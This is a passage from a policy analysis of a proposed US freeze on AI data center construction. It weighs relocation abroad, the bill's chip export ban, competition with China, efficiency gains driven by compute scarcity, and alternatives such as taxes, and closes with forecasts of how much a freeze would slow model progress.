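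Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. A year's delay costs an American data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, enough to drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Construction costs matter less because computing equipment, the largest expense, costs about the same everywhere. The model relies mainly on public data, and the researchers consider the broad patterns more reliable than any one figure.

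The Gulf has money and governments that can override local opposition. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* reports that the UAE's MGX investment fund is backing a joint data center venture in France worth more than $30 billion, and that Saudi Arabia has earmarked $40 billion for AI. But the region is starting from a small base. The article cites a projection that Middle Eastern data center capacity will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Ten gigawatts of data centers running constantly would use about 11% of that, compared with 2% of American generation.

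War has also made the region riskier. Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. One estimate put the price of $100 million of war insurance at $5 million, 19 times the earlier price. In the Carnegie model, a short war would leave a UAE site worth 1.7% less than an American one, so building there would still be better than waiting a year to build in the United States. A long war would leave it worth 7.8% less, and waiting out a one-year freeze would be better.

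Canada looks like the safer choice for American companies. It ranks just behind the United States in the Carnegie model. It has hydroelectric power and a cool climate, and is close enough to serve American users without a noticeable delay. The speed at which provinces can connect new power is more likely to limit construction there than the profitability of a single data center.

Southeast Asia is harder to judge because the Carnegie model includes no country there. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Asterisk notes that building continued elsewhere in the region during Singapore's pause, and predicts the same result from an American freeze. But Singapore is a city-state whose neighbors could take its projects. The United States holds most of the world's AI compute, so its neighbors and allies would have to take on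 far more.

If companies can still export chips, a relocation rate of 10% to 30% seems plausible over the first two or three years of a national freeze. No study directly supports that range, which is based on how much capacity the rest of the world would have to add and how long new sites take to build. The rate could rise in a longer freeze, especially if high compute prices funded new power plants abroad.

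### How the export ban would work

The federal bill is designed to prevent construction from moving abroad. The U.S. Senate text requires the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware." The term covers semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product that contains them, such as computers, networking equipment and storage, which includes nearly all modern electronics. However, the ban applies only to hardware for use in an AI data center or for training or deploying AI models "at scale." The bill defines an AI data center only for its section on construction, so Commerce would have to decide how large a foreign site must be for the ban to cover it.

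The ban would also cover shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports) and transfers within a foreign country. An operator in Malaysia therefore couldn't get around it by buying controlled servers from a dealer in Thailand or from a local company.

The export ban would exempt only countries whose laws on product approval, jobs, and the effects of data centers were "comparable" to those that would end the American freeze. Canada apparently wouldn't qualify by merely copying the American moratorium. If it passed all the safeguards, it could import chips and build data centers while construction in the United States remained frozen. The bill doesn't define "comparable", so a lenient administration could exempt allies with much weaker laws. The export ban also has no end date, so it would continue after the freeze unless Congress repealed it too.

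Few if any countries have laws that match the whole list. If Commerce applied the test strictly and the export ban worked perfectly, the relocation rate would be close to zero, but the ban would also stop foreign data centers unrelated to relocation. In the two-year example, the United States could still replace its own chips, while the rest of the world would receive no new ones. World compute would be about 62% lower than without a freeze, compared with 40% lower under a construction freeze alone.

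The export ban might not work perfectly, partly because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. A ban on shipments leaving the United States would not cover chips sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The "foreign direct product rule" extends American export controls to some foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology, software or equipment. The Commerce Department has applied the rule to advanced chips, but only for specified products and destinations. It would probably have to extend the rule to most of the world, and the bill gives it no detailed instructions for this. It would also need help from Taiwan, South Korea and other allies that would themselves be subject to the ban.

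Smuggling could supply small sites more easily than large ones. A one-gigawatt site would need more than 6,600 racks of GB200s. Smugglers would have trouble hiding that many deliveries, and the finished site's cooling equipment would be visible in satellite images. The sharp rise in black-market chip prices in China in 2026 suggests that smuggling is possible but can't meet demand.

Remote rental is another loophole. The clause covers hardware, so it would not stop an American laboratory from renting existing servers in Finland or a foreign company from renting servers in Texas. These deals would change who used the compute but not the total amount. However, if Canada passed comparable laws, companies there could import new chips and rent them to customers in countries still under the ban.

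Chips made without American technology would be the most complete way around the ban, but few exist. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's 2026 output of AI chips at only 1–2% of American output. In the longer term, according to Asterisk, export controls encourage other countries to develop their own chips. A worldwide ban would give them more reason to do so than the present controls, which mostly target rivals.

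### The China argument

Many opponents of a moratorium say an American freeze would help China. In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Republican, and Kent Conrad, a Democrat, urged Congress to avoid "misguided panic." The argument depends on four claims: that China can expand its data centers, that it can get chips to fill them, that the American lead is small enough to lose, and that losing it would matter.

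China can build more data centers. It generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and its government can override local opposition and speed up permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce.

China is short of chips, and an American freeze on data center construction would not increase Chinese chip production. It could, however, leave American companies with unsold chips and make them lobby harder for permission to sell to China. The federal bill's export clause would block those sales, so the risk of such sales is greater under a freeze without that clause.

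The United States has about 7 times as much compute as China. If it allowed no new power for two years but let operators replace chips, and China's compute grew 4.41-fold, as in the earlier example, the United States would have 3.2 times as much. If it also banned chip replacement, it would have 1.6 times as much. China would need a large supply of imported chips to grow that fast. If it had only its own chips, and made 2% as many as American companies would have made without a freeze, its compute would less than double. The United States would still have at least 3.6 times as much, even if it banned chip replacement.

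A two-year freeze probably wouldn't give China more compute than the United States, but it could greatly narrow the gap, and an open-ended freeze could eventually close it. The American lead in models is smaller than the lead in compute, as DeepSeek has shown. Opponents of a freeze can argue that the United States might lose its lead in models after even a short delay. Supporters can answer that if the lead in models depends so little on compute, limiting compute should also affect it less. Slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese laboratories to the extent that they learn from American models.

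Donald Kimball of the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, is more concerned about customers. In *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, he argues that the country whose platforms developers adopt will win, and compares AI to 5G, where Huawei became established in much of the world. The export clause strengthens this objection, because countries that couldn't buy American hardware would have a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. China doesn't have enough chips to sell them now, but a ban that lasted five or ten years would give Chinese manufacturers a large market to grow into.

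Whether the lead matters depends partly on values. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries with the most compute will gain military power and more influence over international rules. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to develop AI unsafely, and that a close race would push democracies to take more risks. Supporters of a freeze may accept all of this and still think the race is the greater danger. A lead makes AI safer only if the leading country uses some of it to slow down and test its models.

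The Carnegie paper's position is compatible with a joint slowdown, since it calls for a shift in relative progress and not for a faster buildout overall. The federal bill's sponsors cite support for a reciprocal slowdown from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the bill would start the American freeze regardless of what other countries did. The only incentive it offers them is access to American hardware if they adopt a long list of American labor, environmental and safety policies. Asterisk argues that other countries are unlikely to accept that combination, and that the United States could use its influence over chips to seek agreement on AI safety alone.

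A reciprocal pause would begin only when China and other major countries had frozen construction too. Governments could check compliance partly by satellite, which is easier than finding out how each laboratory trains its models. Agreeing on the limits would be difficult. A freeze at current levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China, and China would have little reason to accept that. Equal limits would require the United States to give up most of its advantage, either by shutting down chips or by waiting while China caught up.

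## Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

A freeze would probably push AI laboratories to save some compute, mostly by adopting known methods sooner, but the savings would replace only a small part of the compute lost to the freeze. Companies were already rapidly cutting the cost of running models, so the extra effect of scarcity is hard to isolate.

### What high energy prices did to invention

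In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. The energy crises of the 1970s were a good test of this idea because energy prices rose sharply for reasons that had little to do with energy technology.

The economist David Popp used patents to measure how research responded to energy prices. An early version of the study, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 1999), covers US patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 fields, such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. Popp used each patent's application date to track when the research took place. He also measured energy patents as a share of all patents, so that a general rise in patenting wouldn't look like a response to energy prices.

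*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) found in its final analysis of 11 technologies that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised energy patenting by about 3.5% (an elasticity of 0.354). Some inventors responded very quickly, with Americans filing 10 solar patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975. Popp's estimates imply that about 17% of the full effect came in the year of a price rise, 31% by the second year and 61% by the fifth.

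Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns, since each discovery made the next improvement harder to find.

By these estimates, a short freeze would make laboratories only slightly more efficient. In the earlier example with a demand elasticity of 1, losing 30% of compute raised its price by 43%. With Popp's elasticity, research on saving compute would rise by 4% by the second year and eventually by 13%. Matsuoka assumes that efficiency in running models normally improves by 30% a year. If that is right and the pace rises in proportion to research, then after two years laboratories would get about 2% more out of each chip than they would have without the freeze. Even if the whole long-run response came at once, they would get only 7% more, compared with the 43% they would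 need to make up for the lost compute.

The real response could be several times larger. AI researchers can test and apply an idea within months, while a new energy technology often takes years. Compute is also one of a laboratory's largest costs, so managers notice when its price rises. But the gap between 2% and 43% is so wide that induced innovation alone seems unlikely to close it within two years.

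### New inventions and known savings

When energy gets expensive, companies can also save it without inventing anything, for example by insulating a factory's pipes. Popp's *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001) estimated that about two-thirds of the change in energy use after a price change came from this kind of substitution, and one-third from new technology. New technology matters more over longer periods because inventions accumulate. In Popp's (1998) simulation of a 10% energy tax, substitution mattered more at first, but new technology saved much more energy in the long run.

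The effect of a one- or two-year freeze on efficiency therefore depends mainly on how many known ways to save compute laboratories have not yet used. For example, a laboratory can quickly switch its chatbot to a less precise number format because others have already worked out the method. It can make that switch only once, so a laboratory that had already done so before the freeze would gain nothing.

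### How a laboratory can save compute

The simplest way to save compute is to keep chips busier. The frontier training run described earlier takes 112 million GPU-hours at 25% utilization, but would take 70 million at 40%. Chips that serve users also waste capacity, often because a program reserves more memory for each conversation than it needs. The open-source program vLLM allocates memory in small blocks instead. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), this lets a chip serve two to four times as many tokens at similar speed. The method is several years old, so many companies already use it.

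Lower-precision arithmetic stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. The Korean company SK Telecom reports in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) that its 688-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed within one point when it ran with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Halving the bits cuts the memory its parameters need from 688 gigabytes to about 344, so the model fits on fewer chips.

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's R1, which the Chinese company released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, or about 5.5%. It therefore needs about as much computation per token as a much smaller model, though the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory. Sparsity can also reduce computation on long documents. Ordinary models compare each new token with everything before it, while SK Telecom's A.X K2 compares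 it with 2,048 selected earlier positions. In a text of about 131,000 tokens, that is one position in 64, although selecting them also takes some computation. SK Telecom reports no loss of quality on long texts.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Matsuoka estimates that a developer who combined distillation with further training of open models could match the previous generation of top models in 2026 for about a fortieth of the $1.5 billion cost of a new frontier run. This estimate is modeled rather than measured. Distillation also requires that somebody has already trained the larger model, so it helps followers more than the leading laboratories.

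Caching avoids repeated work. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and companies can reuse them when many requests begin with the same instructions. These results take up a lot of memory, so developers compress them. Matsuoka considers this compression close to its theoretical limit, which is one reason the yearly efficiency gain could fall from 30% to 15%.

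A company can also route easy requests to a cheaper model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that running one standard set of tests cost $5,631 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $712 on GLM-5.2, a less capable Chinese model. If a customer could send 70% of similar work to GLM-5.2, its costs would fall by about 61%. The compute saved could be more or less than that, since prices include profit. The saving disappears if the cheaper model fails and the customer has to repeat the task.

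When these methods aren't enough, companies ration. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within days requests were close to the limit of what its chips could handle, so Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNews' *月之暗面 Kimi K3 因算力緊缺暫停 C 端新用戶訂閱* (2026). Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, a developer found in a test of only 49 requests that an old subscription bought about 1.94 times as much use as a new one at the same price. Rationing may discourage low-value use, but it doesn't reduce the compute each task needs.

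Multiplying the separate savings together can overstate the total saving. If half of a model's serving cost comes from reading its parameters and half from processing long texts, halving the first reduces the total by only a quarter.

### Would competition produce these savings anyway?

One objection is that laboratories already have a reason to become more efficient, because a laboratory that can do the same work with fewer chips earns more money or builds a better model. Google is good evidence for this. It has far more compute than most companies, yet it reduced its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). Cleaner electricity may explain some of that reduction, but surely not most of it.

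Bornstein and Bedi still think the market rewards efficiency too little, because buying more compute is often the simpler way to improve a model. Higher compute prices make some efficiency projects worthwhile. Suppose a method would save 10% of a run that takes 112 million GPU-hours, and developing it would cost $30 million in staff time and delay. The method would save about $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which is less than it costs to develop, but about $45 million at $4.

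The extra savings from a freeze come from projects like this one, which become worthwhile only at the higher price. Nobody seems to have measured how many there are. Rents had already risen sharply in 2026, so laboratories had probably started many of the cheaper projects.

Competition also doesn't fully reward savings that rivals can copy. Popp estimated that the median energy patent eventually saved $14.5 million across the industries he studied, while companies spent about $2.25 million on research per patent. The inventor captured only part of the savings. AI laboratories that publish their methods or lose staff to rivals have the same problem. A freeze makes each saving more valuable but doesn't stop rivals from copying it. Public funding for efficiency research would address that problem more directly.

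Depp (2026) makes a stronger version of the objection in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*. He argues that expensive electricity, scarce water and long waits for grid connections already lead developers to use less, shift computing to off-peak hours or change their technology, and that "bans silence the signal." This is a good argument about new buildings, because a developer who can't build in a county has no reason to work out which cooling system would suit the local water supply.

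A moratorium on new data centers raises the price of compute, so laboratories would have more reason to improve their software, though less reason to improve the design of new data centers.

### How a ban on upgrades would waste power

If the federal bill's ban on "upgrading" covers chip replacement, owners would have to keep running H100s when GB200s could do the same work with about 43% less power.

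Large models make the problem worse because they need so much memory. By Matsuoka's figures, GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision needs about 750 gigabytes, which takes roughly ten H100s or three GB300s. At full power, the ten H100s draw 7 kilowatts and the three GB300s draw 4.2. The H100 also lacks the circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have. Operators of an old hall could still use 4-bit numbers to save memory, but they would miss much of the gain in speed.

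A ban would make software savings more valuable, so laboratories would work harder to compress large models to fit on old chips. But the savings would have to be large to compensate. In the earlier two-year example, chip replacement nearly doubled the computing a frozen fleet could do. To make up for losing that gain, laboratories would have to halve the compute each task needs, on top of the savings they would have made anyway. To match a world with no freeze, they would have to cut it by 77%.

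Whether this counts as a flaw depends on the purpose of the freeze. The hall draws about the same power whichever chips it contains, so the ban would reduce how much computing people got for their electricity without reducing electricity use. Someone who wants to slow AI may welcome that, but it wouldn't help someone worried about the grid.

The definition in the U.S. Senate bill creates a smaller perverse incentive for ordinary cloud companies. Liquid cooling can bring a large site under the moratorium, so an owner who runs no AI could stay exempt by keeping less efficient air-cooled equipment.

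### When efficiency raises total use

Better efficiency doesn't always reduce total use. If a task takes half the compute, it gets cheaper, and customers may want more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose customers buy $N$ tasks, each task takes $c$ units of compute, and compute rents for $r$ per unit. With a demand elasticity of $\varepsilon$,

$$N = A(cr)^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad C = cN = A\,c^{\,1-\varepsilon}\,r^{-\varepsilon}$$

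where $C$ is total compute and $A$ stands for everything else that affects demand. If $c$ halves while the rent stays the same, total compute changes by a factor of $2^{\varepsilon-1}$. It falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

A hard cap on compute changes the result. Total compute can't rise, so the rent moves until customers want exactly the amount available.

| Demand elasticity | Tasks, no cap | Total compute, no cap | Tasks, hard cap | Rent, hard cap |
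|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 0.71× | 2× | 0.50× |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 2× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 1.41× | 2× | 1.26× |
| 2 | 4× | 2× | 2× | 1.41× |

At an elasticity of 1.5, halving the compute per task without a cap nearly triples the number of tasks and raises total compute by 41%. With a cap, customers still get twice as many tasks, and each costs 37% less. Rents rise by 26%, so data center owners also share the gain. The example assumes that compute is the whole cost of a task, which makes the rebound larger than it would be in practice.

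When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with very low prices and reported costs, investors had to guess how much demand would rebound. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between January 24 and 27, partly because cheaper model development seemed likely to reduce chip sales. Demand for AI chips did not decline over the next 18 months, and Taboga concludes that lower costs expanded the use of AI. This is consistent with an elasticity above 1, but the spread of AI agents could also have raised demand.

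Huxiu reports that daily token use in China reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times the level six months earlier. Much of the growth again came from agents, which can use several million tokens on a single complex job.

The cap prevents a rebound only where it applies and only while it lasts. If one state froze construction, companies could use the efficient methods encouraged by the shortage in new data centers elsewhere. If a freeze let companies replace chips, it would cap power instead of compute, so total compute could still grow. When a freeze ended, the lower cost per task would increase demand for new data centers.

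### Chinese laboratories under export controls

China is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Since then, Chinese laboratories have released models close to the best American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer more efficient methods. Bornstein and Bedi also treat DeepSeek as an example of what a strong incentive can do.

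DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the early export rules. DeepSeek reported a compute cost of $5.576 million for training the base model, and R1's reinforcement learning cost about $294,000, according to a later account. Taboga compares these figures with a Stanford estimate of about $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open model from 2024.

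The comparison exaggerates the gap because DeepSeek's base-model figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up 18% of the compute, as they did for Olmo 3, the total cost would have been about $31 million. Taboga notes that the cost figures came mostly from DeepSeek and were questioned in later analyses.

The best evidence that scarcity mattered is what DeepSeek's engineers chose to work on. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how they changed the way they split training across chips to compensate for the H800's limited bandwidth. As Hicks would have predicted, they found ways to use less bandwidth after the export rules made it scarce.

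Other parts of DeepSeek's success fit the theory less well. Its models are sparse, which lets them skip most calculations, but Google researchers had used sparse layers in language models by 2017, years before the controls. DeepSeek refined the idea and applied it boldly. Its method of compressing stored results was more original, but any company that serves long conversations has a reason to want such a method.

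Jin and colleagues looked for a broader pattern by counting Chinese and American papers from 2022 to 2025 on topics such as compression and efficient training, using keywords in titles and abstracts. China's count rose relative to the American one after the 2022 controls, which the researchers describe as an association.

The measure has a serious weakness because it uses the difference between raw counts. If China had 1,000 efficiency papers and the United States had 800, doubling all AI research in both countries would widen the gap from 200 to 400, even though neither country had shifted its attention toward efficiency. Popp avoided this problem by using energy's share of all patents. Using efficiency's share of all AI papers would make the Chinese evidence much more informative.

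### What Kimi K3 adds

Newer models make the link between scarcity and efficiency look weaker. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and performed close to the frontier at release. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes this performance to months of work on the model's design and training. But K3 wasn't especially cheap to use. Running it through the standard tests cost $2,437, which was 57% less than Claude Fable 5 but 3.8 times as much as Grok 4.5.

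Grok 4.5 is a cheap model from xAI, which has one of the largest data centers in the world. This suggests that scarcity is not the main cause of cheap models. However, Grok scored somewhat lower than K3, and its price may not reflect its costs. K3 also generated about 130 million tokens during the tests, twice the median, so it did not use tokens efficiently.

Moonshot cut its prices by about a third with K3.1 Pro, from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the new model as a version of K3 with further training. Reusing K3 saved Moonshot the cost of training a new base model, but companies with plenty of compute also reuse their base models.

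There are several other explanations for the quality of Chinese models:

- **Chips from outside.** As *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes, the export controls did not stop most Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. Rental prices dipped in late 2026 after new US limits on remote access, so those customers had probably been renting a substantial amount. Moonshot itself was seeking "additional" Blackwell chips for its next model, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, which suggests that it already had some.
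- **Stronger models to learn from.** A follower can train on the outputs of a leading model and can see which approaches work. How much Chinese laboratories gain from this is still unclear. If they gain a lot, their low costs partly reflect American spending on compute.
- **Talent.** *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. Many of them would probably have found efficient methods without export controls.

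Chinese companies also keep saying that they don't have enough chips. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, presents the pause in subscriptions as a sign of China's wider chip problem. According to Huxiu, Moonshot had turned down business customers for lack of compute as early as 2024, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. This is evidence that the scarcity is real, despite the rented and smuggled chips, and that efficiency has not removed the need for more compute.

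Scarcity probably sped up some efficiency gains in China, particularly in how chips work together, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it caused most of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that China's existing hardware is probably sufficient for current algorithmic research. If so, Chinese researchers could have made many of the same discoveries with or without export controls.

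An American freeze would also differ from the chip export controls on China in three ways. China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity, so its laboratories can tolerate chips that waste power. Under a freeze, data center space with power would be scarce, and performance per watt would matter most. The controls have also lasted four years, long enough for new methods to accumulate. Finally, Chinese laboratories were following others, while the leading American ones would have to find savings that nobody had found.

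### A freeze, a tax or a standard

A government that mainly wanted efficiency could tax electricity or compute instead of imposing a moratorium. Faivre and Cen argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an electricity tax could encourage more efficient training and inference, and that a tax on reserved power could encourage steadier use. They report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

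The tax would have to be very high to match the incentive from a serious shortage. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would add only about 2.4% to an H100 rent of $2.40 an hour. Raising the rent by 43%, as in the freeze example, would take a tax of about 94 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is 17 times the price of electricity in Houston.

At first, even a high tax might not raise rents much. When the amount of compute is fixed, owners already charge as much as customers will pay, so the tax would come largely out of their profits. Rents would rise later, as the tax discouraged new construction. Owners would have a reason to install more efficient chips as soon as the tax took effect.

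The tax and the freeze also send money to different people. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the 5.2-cent tax would raise about $50 million a year for the government. A freeze that raised the hourly rent per chip from $2.40 to $3.43 would bring the site's owner about $900 million more a year, assuming the chips were always rented at that price. The government could use the tax revenue to fund efficiency research or lower household bills.

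The effect of a tax on efficiency depends on what it covers. A tax on electricity rewards both better software and better chips. A tax on the number of operations rewards better software but not better chips, since the same work incurs the same tax on an H100 as on a GB200. A tax on tokens rewards shorter answers and might lead companies to get more out of each token by using more compute to produce it.

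An efficiency standard has a different weakness, which is that companies gain nothing from exceeding it. Popp found this with the equipment that removes sulfur from power plant smoke. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal plants to remove 90% of the sulfur, so inventors made the equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur. Congress then replaced the requirement with a limited number of tradable pollution permits. There were fewer inventions afterwards, but they improved sulfur removal by 1.71% a year, and in 1995 companies installed 11 new units that removed at least 95%.

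A cooling standard for data centers could have the same problem. If the rule allowed a site to use 30% more power than its computers needed, the owner would have no regulatory reason to go lower. The rule would also treat a chip doing useful work and an idle one alike. Singapore's efficiency rules for data centers have some of the same limits.

A standard for computing itself would need a measure of useful output. Tokens are a poor measure, because a model that generates twice as many for the same task would look twice as productive. The federal bill's quarterly reports wouldn't help, because they would cover each site's energy use but not how much computing it did.

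The options compare as follows.

| Policy | Extra reward for newer chips | Extra reward for better software | Effect on total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on power, chip replacement allowed | Yes | Yes | Caps power but not compute |
| Freeze that also bars chip replacement | No | Yes | Caps both |
| Electricity tax | Yes | Yes | No cap |
| Tax on operations | No | Yes | No cap |
| Cooling standard | No | No | No cap |

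Bornstein and Bedi propose a trading system instead. In one common version, each company gets an allowance based on its output and an efficiency benchmark, and companies that beat the benchmark can sell their unused allowance. Unlike a fixed standard, this rewards savings beyond the required level. But the allowance grows with a company's output, so total compute could keep rising. The government would have to fix the total number of allowances to prevent a rebound, and it could then let companies replace their chips freely.

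## How far a freeze would slow model development

A one-year halt to American data center construction would probably delay the leading AI models by about three to five months. A halt of five or ten years could delay them by years, though by much less if AI systems were already doing most AI research when the halt began. Estimates differ mainly because researchers disagree about how heavily new algorithms depend on compute.

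### Training compute, algorithms and experiments

A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that compute. Researchers often multiply the two to get "effective compute." If a laboratory trains its next model with three times the compute and methods six times as efficient, effective compute rises 18-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute. The method places many models on a single capability scale. A statistical analysis of the leading models then separates gains due to more training compute from gains due to better software, according to Epoch AI.

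If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, algorithms account for 56% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. A freeze that stopped training compute from growing but didn't affect algorithms would then slow model improvement to 56% of its former speed. If the freeze also halved the pace of algorithmic progress, models would improve at 28% of their former speed.

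A freeze could slow algorithmic progress because laboratories find better methods by running experiments, which take compute. A researcher with an idea typically trains small models with and without it, then repeats the test with larger models to see whether the benefit holds. The sixfold estimate comes from years when experiment compute was growing fast, so it may not hold during a freeze.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, though the largest ones could have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for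 AI research. Kaplan's two statements are compatible, because a final training run that uses little compute can depend on a very large number of experiments.

### How fast models are improving

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

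METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

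Progress has also sped up. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. A 3.6-month doubling time is about tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows a similar change, growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

### A model in which research runs on compute

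The most detailed public analysis of a compute slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It starts with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $E$ is experiment compute. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective compute. The second describes how fast algorithms improve. $\lambda$ sets how much additional experiment compute helps, and the larger $\beta$ is, the harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

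If experiment compute grows steadily for long enough, efficiency grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the same rate. Whitfill and his coauthors also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute. The growth of the horizon is then

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If $\gamma$ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

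To check whether $\gamma$ is constant, the team compared models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. The relationship between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with $\gamma$ around 0.45. Ten times the compute therefore gave a horizon nearly three times as long. The line flattened a little at the top, and the team doesn't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

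They then applied the equation to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

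These forecasts concern slower growth in spending, but the model also applies to a freeze. Its most important assumption is that compute is the only thing limiting research. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding research staff to the model. With their estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would eventually reduce the growth of the horizon by about 90%.

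"Eventually" could take a long time. The equation describes a steady state, which the researchers say arrives within months while compute is growing quickly. If experiment compute stopped growing, the adjustment would be much slower, because experiments on the existing chips would keep producing discoveries. If $\beta = 1$, a fixed amount of experiment compute adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. In that case, if efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate the researchers inferred from their data, it would still grow 2.25-fold in the first year after compute stopped growing, and 3.5-fold over two years instead of about 12-fold.

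The seven-month trend behind the forecasts is also out of date. At the current, faster pace, models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) around September 2027. The faster pace is a problem for the theory, which requires compute growth to have accelerated in proportion.

### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Model forecasts how AI will automate AI research. In an online discussion of data center bans in early 2026, one of its developers used it to estimate what would happen if training and experiment compute both stopped growing. The estimate used the parameter settings of another developer, Daniel Kokotajlo.

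| Compute growth stops | Automated coding arrives | From automated coding to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

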